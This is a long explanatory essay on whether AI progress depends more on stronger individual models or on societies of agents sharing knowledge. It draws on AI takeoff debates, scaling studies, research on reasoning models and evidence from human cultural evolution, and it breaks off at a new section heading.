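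Some of this reflects more than individual ability in a narrow sense. Claude took the exam "with tools", which usually include web search, and a model that looks up what people have published is learning from others, at least by the biologists' definition. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so nearly 30 points of that score depended on the software around the model.

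Developers have also spent enormous sums on improving single models and far less on societies of agents, which is what Evans and colleagues object to. The record shows that improving the individual works extremely well, but not what the same money would have achieved if spent on societies of agents.

### How much of the progress is architecture

By most estimates, computation rather than network design accounts for the largest share of the gains in model performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much computation a model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. That amount halved about every eight months as algorithms improved. Growth in the computation developers used contributed even more to performance.

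The figures that Gundlach and colleagues worked with allow a rough split between the contributions of computation and algorithms. If computation grew by a factor of ten million and algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient, "effective" computation grew by a factor of about 220 billion. On a logarithmic scale, about 62% of that growth came from raw computation and 38% from algorithms. Architecture is only part of the 38%, which also includes training methods and most of the gains from better data selection, since that too lowers the computation a model needs. The split is partly a matter of convention, because the factors multiply and the Transformer's advantage grew with computation.

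Comparing a single model before and after further training is cleaner. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek took a language model already trained on text and gave it reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On a demanding American mathematics competition for school pupils, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The architecture stayed the same, while the training method and the amount of computation used for training changed. Results like this support the claim that better individual learners matter, but give little support to the narrower claim about architecture.

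Google DeepMind gave a similar account of its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. The company's internal index of capability had been rising at a steady rate, and its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. Google credited more computation and more organisational investment, not a new design. Companies do not publish enough for outsiders to check such accounts, and they have reasons not to reveal a design that works, but Google's explanation fits the studies of older models.

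### General methods and inherited knowledge

Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but the program later stops improving, and a general method that can use far more computation overtakes it. In chess, deep search beat programs built around human strategic ideas. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play did the same about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced features that people had designed.

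Sutton concludes that researchers should build in methods for discovering things, mainly search and learning, and leave out what people have already discovered. This conclusion undermines any theory that progress comes mainly from clever architecture, and it casts doubt on inherited human knowledge as the main route to greater intelligence. Language models fit it awkwardly, because they use a general method at enormous scale but get their competence from text that people wrote.

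In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that imitates human reasoning can inherit human mistakes. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have reasoned in terms of Newton's mechanics. To surpass the people it learned from, an agent has to make predictions, act and observe the results. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated around 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

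Silver and Sutton still include people in an agent's experience. For instance, someone who eats a cake made from an agent's recipe can tell the agent whether it tasted good. They oppose training an agent only on human judgements made before anyone has seen the consequences of its actions.

The bitter lesson, however, is more about how agents should learn than how many there should be, and it doesn't require a single learner. A population of agents that explores and shares its results is another general method that can use more computation. Self-play, which Sutton uses as an example, also gives the learner an opponent.

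### What this means for the speed of takeoff

In debates about AI, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the economist Robin Hanson expected a gradual process like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people's inventions build on one another over decades. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

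Yudkowsky expects a much more abrupt change, and his main evidence is again apes. In the debate with Christiano, he says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. He argues that evolution can have added only a modest number of genes to produce that difference, so a small change in design must be able to produce a very large gain in general ability. Humans later built nuclear plants with brains that had evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals. If AI design contains a similar step, one project could take it before the rest of the world had time to adapt.

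Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, but AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they will exploit each partial improvement as soon as it works. He argues that years before a system can improve itself explosively in a day, another will be able to do so in a month. Yudkowsky answers that continuous development can have sudden effects. For example, a nuclear pile does almost nothing just below the critical point but sets off a chain reaction just above it.

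The cultural explanation of human success seems to support Christiano's view. In the comments, the forecaster Matthew Barnett agrees that individual people are smarter than individual chimpanzees, but attributes most of our power to accumulated technology. He argues that beginning to accumulate culture at all was an enormous leap that can happen only once. An AI that accumulated knowledge slightly faster than people would join the human economy as one more input, like a brilliant professor whom employers could copy.

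In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope estimates how much culture sped up human progress. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when the individual died. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 now survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers already keep what their models learn in training, so he thinks AI has no comparable loss to eliminate and expects no comparable jump.

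Yudkowsky considered this kind of argument in 2013. He accepted that going from no accumulation to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot, but doubted that a species as young as ours had already collected most of the gains. He asked why the printing press seemed to bring larger returns than speech or writing had, if crossing the threshold gave its benefits only once.

People who stress culture don't always expect gradual progress, either. The model of brain evolution that Shah discussed includes a feedback loop in which better social learning makes a larger brain more worthwhile, and a larger brain improves social learning. Shah said this moved him slightly towards expecting sudden jumps in AI, because evolution seemed to have stumbled on the right combination of abilities. The dispute over social learning therefore bears more on where a takeoff would happen than on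 how fast it would be. One laboratory with a better learner could pull far ahead if individual ability matters most, but if shared knowledge matters most, its lead would depend on how much of the rest of the world's knowledge it could use and how quickly rivals could copy its own.

Recent progress gives some support to both pictures. ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to mostly solved in eight months, which looks abrupt. But Edouard Harris notes in the same comments that performance on a given skill often follows an S-shaped curve, so a steady increase in general ability can carry a model through the steep part in one step. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. However, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in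 November its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

### Laboratories are societies too

Supporters of social learning can answer this evidence by pointing out that the laboratories that produce better models are themselves societies with a cumulative culture. Their researchers build on decades of published work, share code, and inherit methods from colleagues who have left. The paper that introduced the Transformer, for example, had eight authors and drew on earlier research into how networks could attend to parts of a text. If single models improve because a society improves them, their record may be evidence for social learning.

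The objection is right about the source of the progress, but it doesn't follow that AI agents need a society of their own. Someone trying to improve an AI system can still choose between training it better and giving it other agents to learn from. DeepSeek's staff used a great deal of shared human knowledge to design their training method, but the 55-point gain came from training one model, without a population of models.

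This reply becomes weaker as AI takes over the research. Axios reported in August 2026 that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. At Google, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. As people do less of this work, more of the society that improves the models will be AI agents, which will need to record failed experiments, reuse one another's code and decide whose results to trust. The quality of their shared knowledge would then directly affect the quality of the next individual model.

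Yudkowsky's ranking of better minds over more minds implies that such a laboratory, with a fixed budget, should gain more from a few copies of a stronger model than from many copies of a weaker one. That prediction could fail if research is held up by experiments rather than by a lack of ideas. A brilliant researcher who has to wait a week for each result may learn less in a year than a dozen ordinary ones who run different experiments in parallel and read one another's notes.

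## The case that the two cannot be separated

Some researchers doubt that a laboratory can treat stronger models and more models as separate options. They argue that a capable learner gains little unless there is plenty to learn from others, and that shared knowledge is of little use to learners who can't absorb it. Others point out that a language model already consists largely of what people have passed on to one another, or that a single model may reason much as a group does.

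### Large brains need something to learn

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues developed the model of evolution that Shah was answering. They assume that a larger brain is a greater burden on an animal but can hold more useful knowledge, which helps the animal survive and reproduce. The animal can acquire this knowledge alone or from others, up to the amount its brain can hold.

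In their simulation, an animal with an empty brain of size 50 has a 25% chance of dying before it reproduces. The risk rises with the square of brain size, so at size 100 the animal is certain to die. Knowledge lowers the risk by an amount that depends on the environment. In the middle of the range of environments they tested, filling a brain of size 50 with useful knowledge cuts the risk to about 9%.

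The simulation usually starts with 50 groups of ten animals that have tiny brains and learn only by themselves. It runs for 200,000 generations, equivalent to five or six million years of human evolution. Brain size and the tendency to learn from others are inherited, with occasional mutations. An animal that learns alone gains knowledge in proportion to its brain size, while one that learns from another gets a fraction of what its teacher knows, with some random error. These errors occasionally leave a learner knowing more than its teacher, and others can then copy the improvement.

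A young animal that learns only from others gets no immediate benefit from a larger brain than its parents had, because nobody around it knows enough to fill the extra space. Copying is not enough by itself either. When Muthukrishna and colleagues started their simulation with only social learners, individual learners soon took over because there was almost nothing worth copying. Social learning regained the advantage only after the individual learners had built up enough knowledge.

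Brain size and knowledge are therefore closely linked among the simulated species that rely mainly on social learning, with a correlation of 0.99. Among species that mostly learn alone, it is 0.78. The correlation between brain size and group size is 0.72 among the social learners and 0.42 among the others, while studies of real primates have found values between 0.48 and 0.61.

Few of the species that Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated reached cumulative culture, which they defined as an average member having less than a one in a thousand chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge alone. When the animals started as social learners, cumulative culture emerged under a wide range of conditions once copying kept more than 85% of the teacher's knowledge. When they started by learning alone, copying had to be almost perfect. At 85%, about half the knowledge would disappear in four rounds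 of copying if nobody made improvements or chose better teachers. The ancestors also had to be fairly good at learning alone. If they were too good, copying rarely caught on, and if they were poor at it, their descendants ended up with smaller brains and less knowledge.

The model supports the claim that ability and culture can drive each other, but it assumes part of the connection. In the model, brain size limits how much knowledge an individual can hold, and larger brains are also better at individual learning. Muthukrishna and colleagues also say they made the starting conditions harder for social learning, which may exaggerate how rare cumulative culture is. Rival explanations of large brains include the need to deceive competitors or keep track of relationships. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* points out that the cultural explanation is compatible with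 most of them, since it applies to any useful skill that is mentally demanding and needs accurate copying. That flexibility also makes the cultural explanation harder to test against its rivals.

The closest AI equivalent of an empty brain is a large network trained on too little text. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, gives the example of Chinchilla, a language model that outperformed larger models with too little training. But a network can learn from stored text without live teachers or companions, so the comparison shows that a larger model needs more knowledge, but not that it needs a society of other agents.

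### Hanson on content and architecture

Hanson made a similar argument about AI in his debate with Yudkowsky, on a blog in 2008 and on stage in 2011. Both men admired Eurisko, a program from the 1980s that could improve its own methods, but they drew different lessons from it. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that researchers overrated architecture and that programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He went on to build Cyc, a database of hand-entered common-sense facts. A program could use it to draw inferences from, for example, the fact that Bob is an engineer. Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Lenat's view seemed reasonable.

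On this view, knowledge improves the learner, because someone who already knows a lot can learn new things faster. Hanson predicts in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary he wrote on Overcoming Bias after the 2011 debate, that the abilities of future superintelligences will come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with new architecture adding only a little.

Hanson also uses culture to explain why humans did so much better than chimpanzees. In his account, language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and humans had more use for culture because their hands were free and they ranged more widely. He argues that culture brings only small benefits until it has enough support, and that by then chimpanzees could not copy enough from humans to catch up. Yudkowsky had argued that chimpanzees cannot work as scientists because their brains lack some design feature.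 Hanson replies that chimpanzees are clever enough to do simple jobs in human society but don't do those either, because most animals refuse to take orders.

Hanson also argues from economic history. The change that first set humans apart made the population that could survive grow faster, without immediately making it larger. The same was true of farming and industry. He concludes that any new feature of the human brain must have helped mainly by spreading innovations. If so, the value of the better brain depended on having other people to share them with.

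The record since then favours each man on different points. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of predictions from the debate, counts Yudkowsky as clearly right that Cyc was not a promising route to AI, and Hanson as right that computation would matter a great deal and that AI architectures would become more alike. Hanson had expected programs to be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary writing. One reader of his blog asked whether an AI might skip curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, digitised books and the open web, which is roughly how language models were trained.

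Hanson was right that content mattered, but wrong about how to get it into a machine. Much of the text that language models now learn from already existed in 2008. It became useful to AI on this scale only when researchers had networks and computers able to absorb it.

The two men also disagreed about whether AIs could exchange what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs with the same architecture would form their own concepts, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson expected architectures to converge as the field matured, which would make sharing easier. Most language models now use the Transformer, but readers of the review objected that averaging two networks' weights works only if they had the same starting point and early training. Agents with different histories can still communicate in text. How much else they can share depends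 on how similar their internal workings are, so the design of the individual partly determines what a group can do.

### Language models as products of culture

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that a large model is primarily a technology that lets people use information others have accumulated, rather than an intelligent agent. They compare it to writing and print, and to markets and bureaucracies, which summarise what many people know in a form that others can act on. For example, a buyer can respond to a market price without knowing how the product was made. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

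If this is right, a better individual model and more shared knowledge are partly the same thing. Farrell and colleagues say that the fairly simple algorithms behind these models "are not really the key" to their success.

Farrell and colleagues still think the individual is important, because "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." They argue that cultural technologies would be useless without someone who could observe the world, test their beliefs and form new goals, as people can. In March 2025, they thought AI systems were very far from having these abilities, and that more data and computation would not turn large models into agents.

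Progress since then has weakened part of this argument. Genewein and colleagues (2026) list an AI-generated proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. They also report that an AI found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. These results were not in any existing text for a model to summarise. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The new results bear less on that claim, because a system can discover things without having motives of its own.

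Farrell and colleagues also suggest building "society-like" groups in which models with different perspectives debate one another. They reason that a large model is most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones, so relying on one model could make thought more uniform. Their paper does not test this proposal.

### A discussion inside one model

Other researchers have looked for social interaction inside a single model. Reasoning models are language models trained through reinforcement learning to write out a long train of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that these models improve by simulating a conversation between different points of view, not just by thinking for longer.

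They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models, including one related to each reasoning model. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted how often each train of thought contained a question followed by an answer, a switch to a different approach, a conflict between two views, or an attempt to reconcile them. Its counts agreed fairly well with those of a human rater.

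DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its non-reasoning counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and about 21 points more likely to switch perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. These figures account for reasoning models writing more. The non-reasoning models showed little of this behaviour whatever their size, and DeepSeek-R1 showed more of it on harder problems.

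Kim and colleagues also had the judge count the distinct voices in each train of thought. It counted seven when DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". One voice proposed new wordings, and another objected that "deep-seated" had not been in the original. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 real debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers were close to the truth, and in debates between two people it assigned 82% of the text to the right speaker.

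This shows that the judge can separate real speakers, but not that a model's train of thought contains separate speakers. One person thinking aloud also raises objections and changes direction, so a judge that has to divide that person's words into voices may find several.

### What more dialogue did

Kim and colleagues then changed the amount of dialogue directly in an 8-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activity into 32,768 simpler patterns, or features. They picked a feature that tends to be active when a speaker expresses surprise or realisation, as in "Oh!". About two-thirds of its occurrences are in conversation.

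The test was a number puzzle called Countdown. For example, the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model normally solved 27.1% of 1,024 puzzles. It solved 54.8% when Kim and colleagues strengthened the surprise feature and 23.8% when they weakened it. Strengthening the feature also made the model question itself more and check its results about six more times per puzzle.

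The gain is large, but it isn't clear that conversation caused it. A randomly chosen conversational feature raised accuracy by only about four percentage points more than a random non-conversational one, so most of the effect was specific to the surprise feature. Expressing surprise may prompt a model to check its work, which can help without any sense of talking to someone else.

### What reinforcement learning produced

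In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion weights, which had not been trained as a chatbot, on Countdown puzzles. Correct answers earned 90% of the reward, the right format earned 10%, and dialogue earned nothing. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. The model also began to ask itself questions and compare competing ideas more often, although it rarely reconciled them. By step 120, the judge identified two characters, one working methodically and the other trying things out, and the model had started to write "we".

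To test whether dialogue speeds up learning, they first trained some copies on worked solutions written as conversations and others on solutions written as monologues. Both sets covered the same problems and had correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the copies trained on conversations reached about 38% accuracy, and those trained on monologues reached about 28%. In a different small model, the accuracies after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

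This is the strongest evidence that the form of the reasoning matters, because the problems and answers were the same. But the original 3-billion-weight model, which had been trained on neither kind of solution, eventually caught up with the copies trained on conversations. Training on conversations first therefore sped up learning but was not necessary for reaching the same accuracy. The experiments also used small models on simple arithmetic and on spotting false political headlines, so they don't show how much dialogue helps a leading model with research.

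*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a later study of 15,282 trains of thought from 15 models, suggests caution about the comparison between reasoning models and ordinary ones. It distinguishes how common a behaviour is from how strongly it is associated with correct answers, because long reasoning is easy to mistake for reliable reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 questions itself more often, but that alone does not show that the questions make it more accurate. Kim and colleagues' experiments with the surprise feature and with training data are better evidence, because they changed the behaviour directly.

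### One mind or a group?

Evans and colleagues treat these results as evidence that intelligence is social even within a single mind. They see today's reasoning models as producing one conversation, like the transcript of a town hall meeting, whereas effective groups also have hierarchy, specialisation and several discussions at once. They imagine an agent splitting a problem among copies of itself, where any copy could form another group for a subproblem and each group would dissolve when it finished.

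The same results also suggest that one model can replace a group for some purposes. DeepSeek-R1 is a single network whose "voices" share the same weights and the same question. Human teams need several people partly because one person knows only so much and tends to defend a first opinion. If a single model can raise and answer its own objections, it may get part of the benefit of debate without using separate agents. This is consistent with Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof that agents that start with identical information cannot add to it by talking.

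But an internal debate does not replace sharing new discoveries across a population, and the model's thoughts disappear when the task ends unless someone saves them. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the model is simulating a group or one mind that simulates a group.

The papers behind this view are also not fully independent, since James Evans co-wrote the paper on large models as cultural technologies, the study of reasoning models and the essay on the next intelligence explosion. Their conclusion may still be right, but it would have stronger support if three separate groups had reached it.

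### Several routes at once

Genewein and colleagues consider four routes from human-level AI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define roughly as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The routes are more computation and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of agents, and AI systems that improve AI. They call coordination among many agents a "plausible pathway" and say that several routes may run in parallel. Leibo, a co-author of the report, helped develop the idea of autocurricula.

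They also divide the ways AI might improve itself into three kinds, each with a parallel in human evolution. Better designs correspond to genes, and reusable products such as proofs, software and notes correspond to culture. Specialisation corresponds to the division of labour. Without it, they say, Einstein would have been too busy finding food to develop general relativity, even if he had owned every relevant book.

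Human genes change slowly, so most recent gains in human capability came from culture and cooperation. AI systems can change their own designs quickly, so Genewein and colleagues think design could matter much more for AI than for modern humans. They are also unsure how much cooperation will contribute. Today's groups of agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions, and their gains often come from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation.

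Knowledge can also move from the shared store into individual models. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen, then trained the network on the results. Similarly, the proofs and code that agents write today could become training data for the next model. An improvement that began as shared knowledge would then look like an improvement in the individual model.

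### What each doubling is worth

A simple formula shows what it could mean for ability and knowledge to depend on each other. Suppose

output = A^0.6 × K^0.4

where A is individual ability and K is shared knowledge. This is only an illustration. The exponents are arbitrary, and nobody has established that AI progress follows such a formula.

| Change | Output is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Double individual ability | 1.52 |
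| Double shared knowledge | 1.32 |
| Double both | 2.00 |
| Double shared knowledge twice | 1.74 |

If either quantity is zero, output is zero, so no share of the output can be credited to ability alone. It is still possible to ask which one to improve next, and the answer depends on the cost of each improvement as well as the exponents. Suppose it costs $1 million to double shared knowledge and $2 million to double ability. A budget of $2 million could double ability once, multiplying output by 1.52, or double knowledge twice, multiplying it by 1.74. With these exponents, knowledge is the better purchase whenever doubling ability costs more than one and a half times as much as doubling knowledge.

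If knowledge also improves the next model, counting only its immediate benefit undervalues the shared store. For example, if doubling K let developers train a model with 20% more ability, output would rise by a factor of 1.47 instead of 1.32, almost as much as from doubling ability directly.

The formula also assumes that shared knowledge is more useful to more capable agents, which may be false. A strong model might work out for itself what a weaker one has to look up, so a library of standard methods would help it less. Records of experiments would still help it, because reasoning cannot reliably replace measurement.

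## Human and animal evidence

Every side in this debate appeals to human evolution, because it is the only known case of a species going from ape-level tool use to science. This case favours building better individual models if humans succeeded mainly because each person is cleverer than an ape, and social learning among agents if they succeeded mainly because they could learn from one another.

### Children and apes on the same tests

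Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested two hypotheses about how human and ape cognition differ. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, our larger brains make us better at all kinds of thinking, including remembering, learning and drawing inferences, so children should beat apes at every kind of task. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, children start with special skills for communicating and learning from others, and acquire most other human abilities through culture. Before school age, they should therefore be well ahead only on social tasks.

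Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia, in close contact with people. In the physical tasks, the children and apes had to keep track of hidden rewards, compare quantities or choose a suitable tool. In the social tasks, they had to follow someone's gaze, use a hint about where a reward was, or solve a problem after watching a demonstration.

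| Share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Cause and effect | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding what others see and intend | 65% | 40% | 36% |

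Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, though chimpanzees were better at using a stick to reach a reward (74% against 23%). The largest gap was in learning from a demonstration.

The results fit the cultural explanation well, with some exceptions. Children did better than both ape species on three of the four tasks on cause and effect, including one that required using a noise to locate a hidden reward. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human skill may therefore be understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions, which would be a more general ability than a talent for culture. The experimenters were also human, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage, although earlier studies using the same social tasks found no significant effect. The children were shyer than the apes with new people and objects.

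Age is a bigger limitation. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and had most of their development ahead of them. A tie at that age doesn't show that a larger brain gives human adults no advantage in physical reasoning. Children's brains continue to mature as they absorb more culture, and a test at a single age can't separate the two influences.

The study shows that the human advantage appears early and is largest in learning from others. This is an ability of the individual child, and both sides of the debate can cite it.

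### How many teachers a skill needs

If people's main advantage is learning from one another, the number of people they can learn from should matter. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) turns this idea into a formula. It models N learners who all try to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation, such as the best maker of fishing nets.

Most learners end up less skilled than the expert they copy, because watching an expert doesn't reveal everything the expert knows. The most likely result falls short of the expert's skill by α, and β measures how widely results vary. Occasionally a learner makes a lucky mistake or has a good idea and ends up better than the expert.

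Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The average of this curve lies 0.577β above its most likely value, so

new average = expert's skill − α + 0.577β

The expert was the best of N people whose own skills followed the same kind of curve. With this distribution, the best of N people is on average β × ln N above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. A group of one has no advantage, since its best member is also its average member. The best of ten is 2.3β above average, and the best of a thousand is 6.9β above. Substituting the old average plus β × ln N for the expert's skill gives

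change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore grows only if N is greater than

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to copy. If it is 7, the group needs about 616 learners to avoid losing the skill.

| α/β | Learners needed | With 4,000 learners | With 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | improves | improves |
| 7 | 616 | improves | improves |
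| 8 | 1,674 | improves | declines |
| 9 | 4,550 | declines | declines |

The same fall in population can thus destroy a difficult skill while only slowing the improvement of an easier one.

The formula can also be used to compare the effects of better learners and more learners. If learners improve enough to lose β less skill in each copy, skill grows by an extra β per generation, the same gain as from multiplying the population by 2.7. Doubling the population adds 0.69β per generation, whether it goes from 100 to 200 people or from one million to two million. Henrich did not use the formula this way, since he assumed that all human populations have the same mental abilities, but it implies that better learning can make up for a very large difference in population size.

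### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People probably walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. People across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

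Archaeologists have also found signs that Tasmanians gave up tools they once had. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, and one for every 15 stone tools 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer. Henrich estimates that isolation left roughly 800 to 1,000 learners for any given skill, which he thinks was enough to maintain simple techniques but not the hardest ones.

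Others had suggested that Tasmanians dropped these tools because they were of little use in the local climate. In response, Henrich points to Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is colder than Tasmania and offered similar food. People there used bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn bark canoes. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they had contact with bigger groups to the north.

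Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute Henrich's evidence. They say that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Long after abandoning them, Tasmanians were still making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and passing on many songs, dances and stories. All of these are harder to learn than making a bone point, so by Henrich's definition they should have disappeared first.

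This is a serious objection, because the model explains the loss of difficult skills and not easy ones. Henrich also counts some of the missing tools as either lost or never developed. He argues that a small, isolated population explains both, but a tool that Tasmanians never had cannot show that a skill decayed. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply to Vaesen and colleagues, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues leave Tasmania for a separate paper and say that little in the theory depends on this case. Tasmania therefore illustrates the model well but is weak evidence for it.

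### Do larger populations have more complex tools?

Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that tested whether population size predicts the complexity of a society's technology while accounting for at least one other explanation. Only two found that it did, one in ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania and the other in food-producing groups on several continents. The other six found no effect of population, and four of those found that only environmental risk mattered. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 farming and herding societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones, even after accounting for the risk of running out of food.

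Henrich and colleagues respond that many of these studies mismeasured the formula's N, which is the number of people who share knowledge. A census of one group leaves out the neighbours it exchanges ideas with. For example, the bow and arrow reached prehistoric Texas from elsewhere in North America. A small group with many contacts can therefore have a larger N than a big isolated one.

The distinction follows from the model and is important for AI, because a thousand agents that never exchange anything are a thousand populations of one. But it makes the theory harder to test. Nobody recorded how often prehistoric groups visited one another, so a supporter can explain almost any small society with complex tools by supposing that it was well connected to other groups.

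The two sides also disagree about how people learn. In studies of small-scale societies, children seem to learn mostly from their parents, and Vaesen and colleagues found that population size has no effect if people copy only their parents or only the majority. Henrich and colleagues reply with a formula from the 2004 paper. If people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in skill is multiplied by p. When p is one in ten, skills grow or decay a tenth as fast, but the number of learners needed for skills to grow stays the same. Population size stops mattering only if nobody ever copies the best person. Henrich and colleagues cite the Aka, foragers in central Africa, who first learn from their parents but also learn from great hunters and respected shamans.

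That is a good reply on the mathematics, although a tenfold slowdown could make the effect hard to find in real societies. Larger societies also tend to have more specialists, who spend longer practising fewer skills, and neither of the two positive studies in the review controlled for this. Singh and Derex argue more broadly in *Beyond social learning* that the emphasis on social learning has distracted researchers from other causes of cultural change.

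### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments can vary group size directly. In a 2013 study by Derex and colleagues, described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They could make either a simple arrowhead or a complicated fishing net. They could also see other members' scores and choose one person's product to look at.

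Larger groups were more likely to keep making the net. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, compared the results with what would be expected if being in a group made no difference to individuals. A person alone had an estimated 80% chance of making only arrowheads at the end of the game. The chance that all four members of a group would do so independently is then 0.8⁴, or 41%.

| Group size | Groups | Making only arrowheads at the end | Expected if members were independent |
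|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 (53%) | 64% |
| 4 | 12 | 5 (42%) | 41% |
| 8 | 12 | 2 (17%) | 17% |
| 16 | 12 | 1 (8%) | 3% |

The observed and expected figures are close. Large groups kept the net mainly because they were more likely to include somebody who could still make it. Derex regards this as support for the theory, because Henrich's model depends on the same effect of numbers. Andersson and Read (*Group size and cultural complexity*, 2014) had reanalysed the experiment and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex objects that they inferred each individual's ability from the group's result. In the data on individuals, people in larger groups did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

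The experiment shows that larger groups are less likely to lose a skill. It doesn't show that sharing is an efficient use of effort, because 16 players make eight times as many attempts as two, as with the groups searching for a prize in a thousand boxes.

In a second experiment, reported in *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014), learners saw the work of either one or five teachers from the previous generation. One task was to reproduce a picture with image-editing software. Over ten generations, learners with five teachers improved steadily, while those with one did not improve. Another task was tying difficult knots, beginning with a generation of trained experts. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster with one teacher. In this task, most learners with five teachers chose to watch only one of them, so the main benefit of having five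 was the chance to pick a good one, as in Henrich's model. *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi, 2014) also reports a benefit from larger groups, using jigsaw puzzles.

### When more teachers don't help

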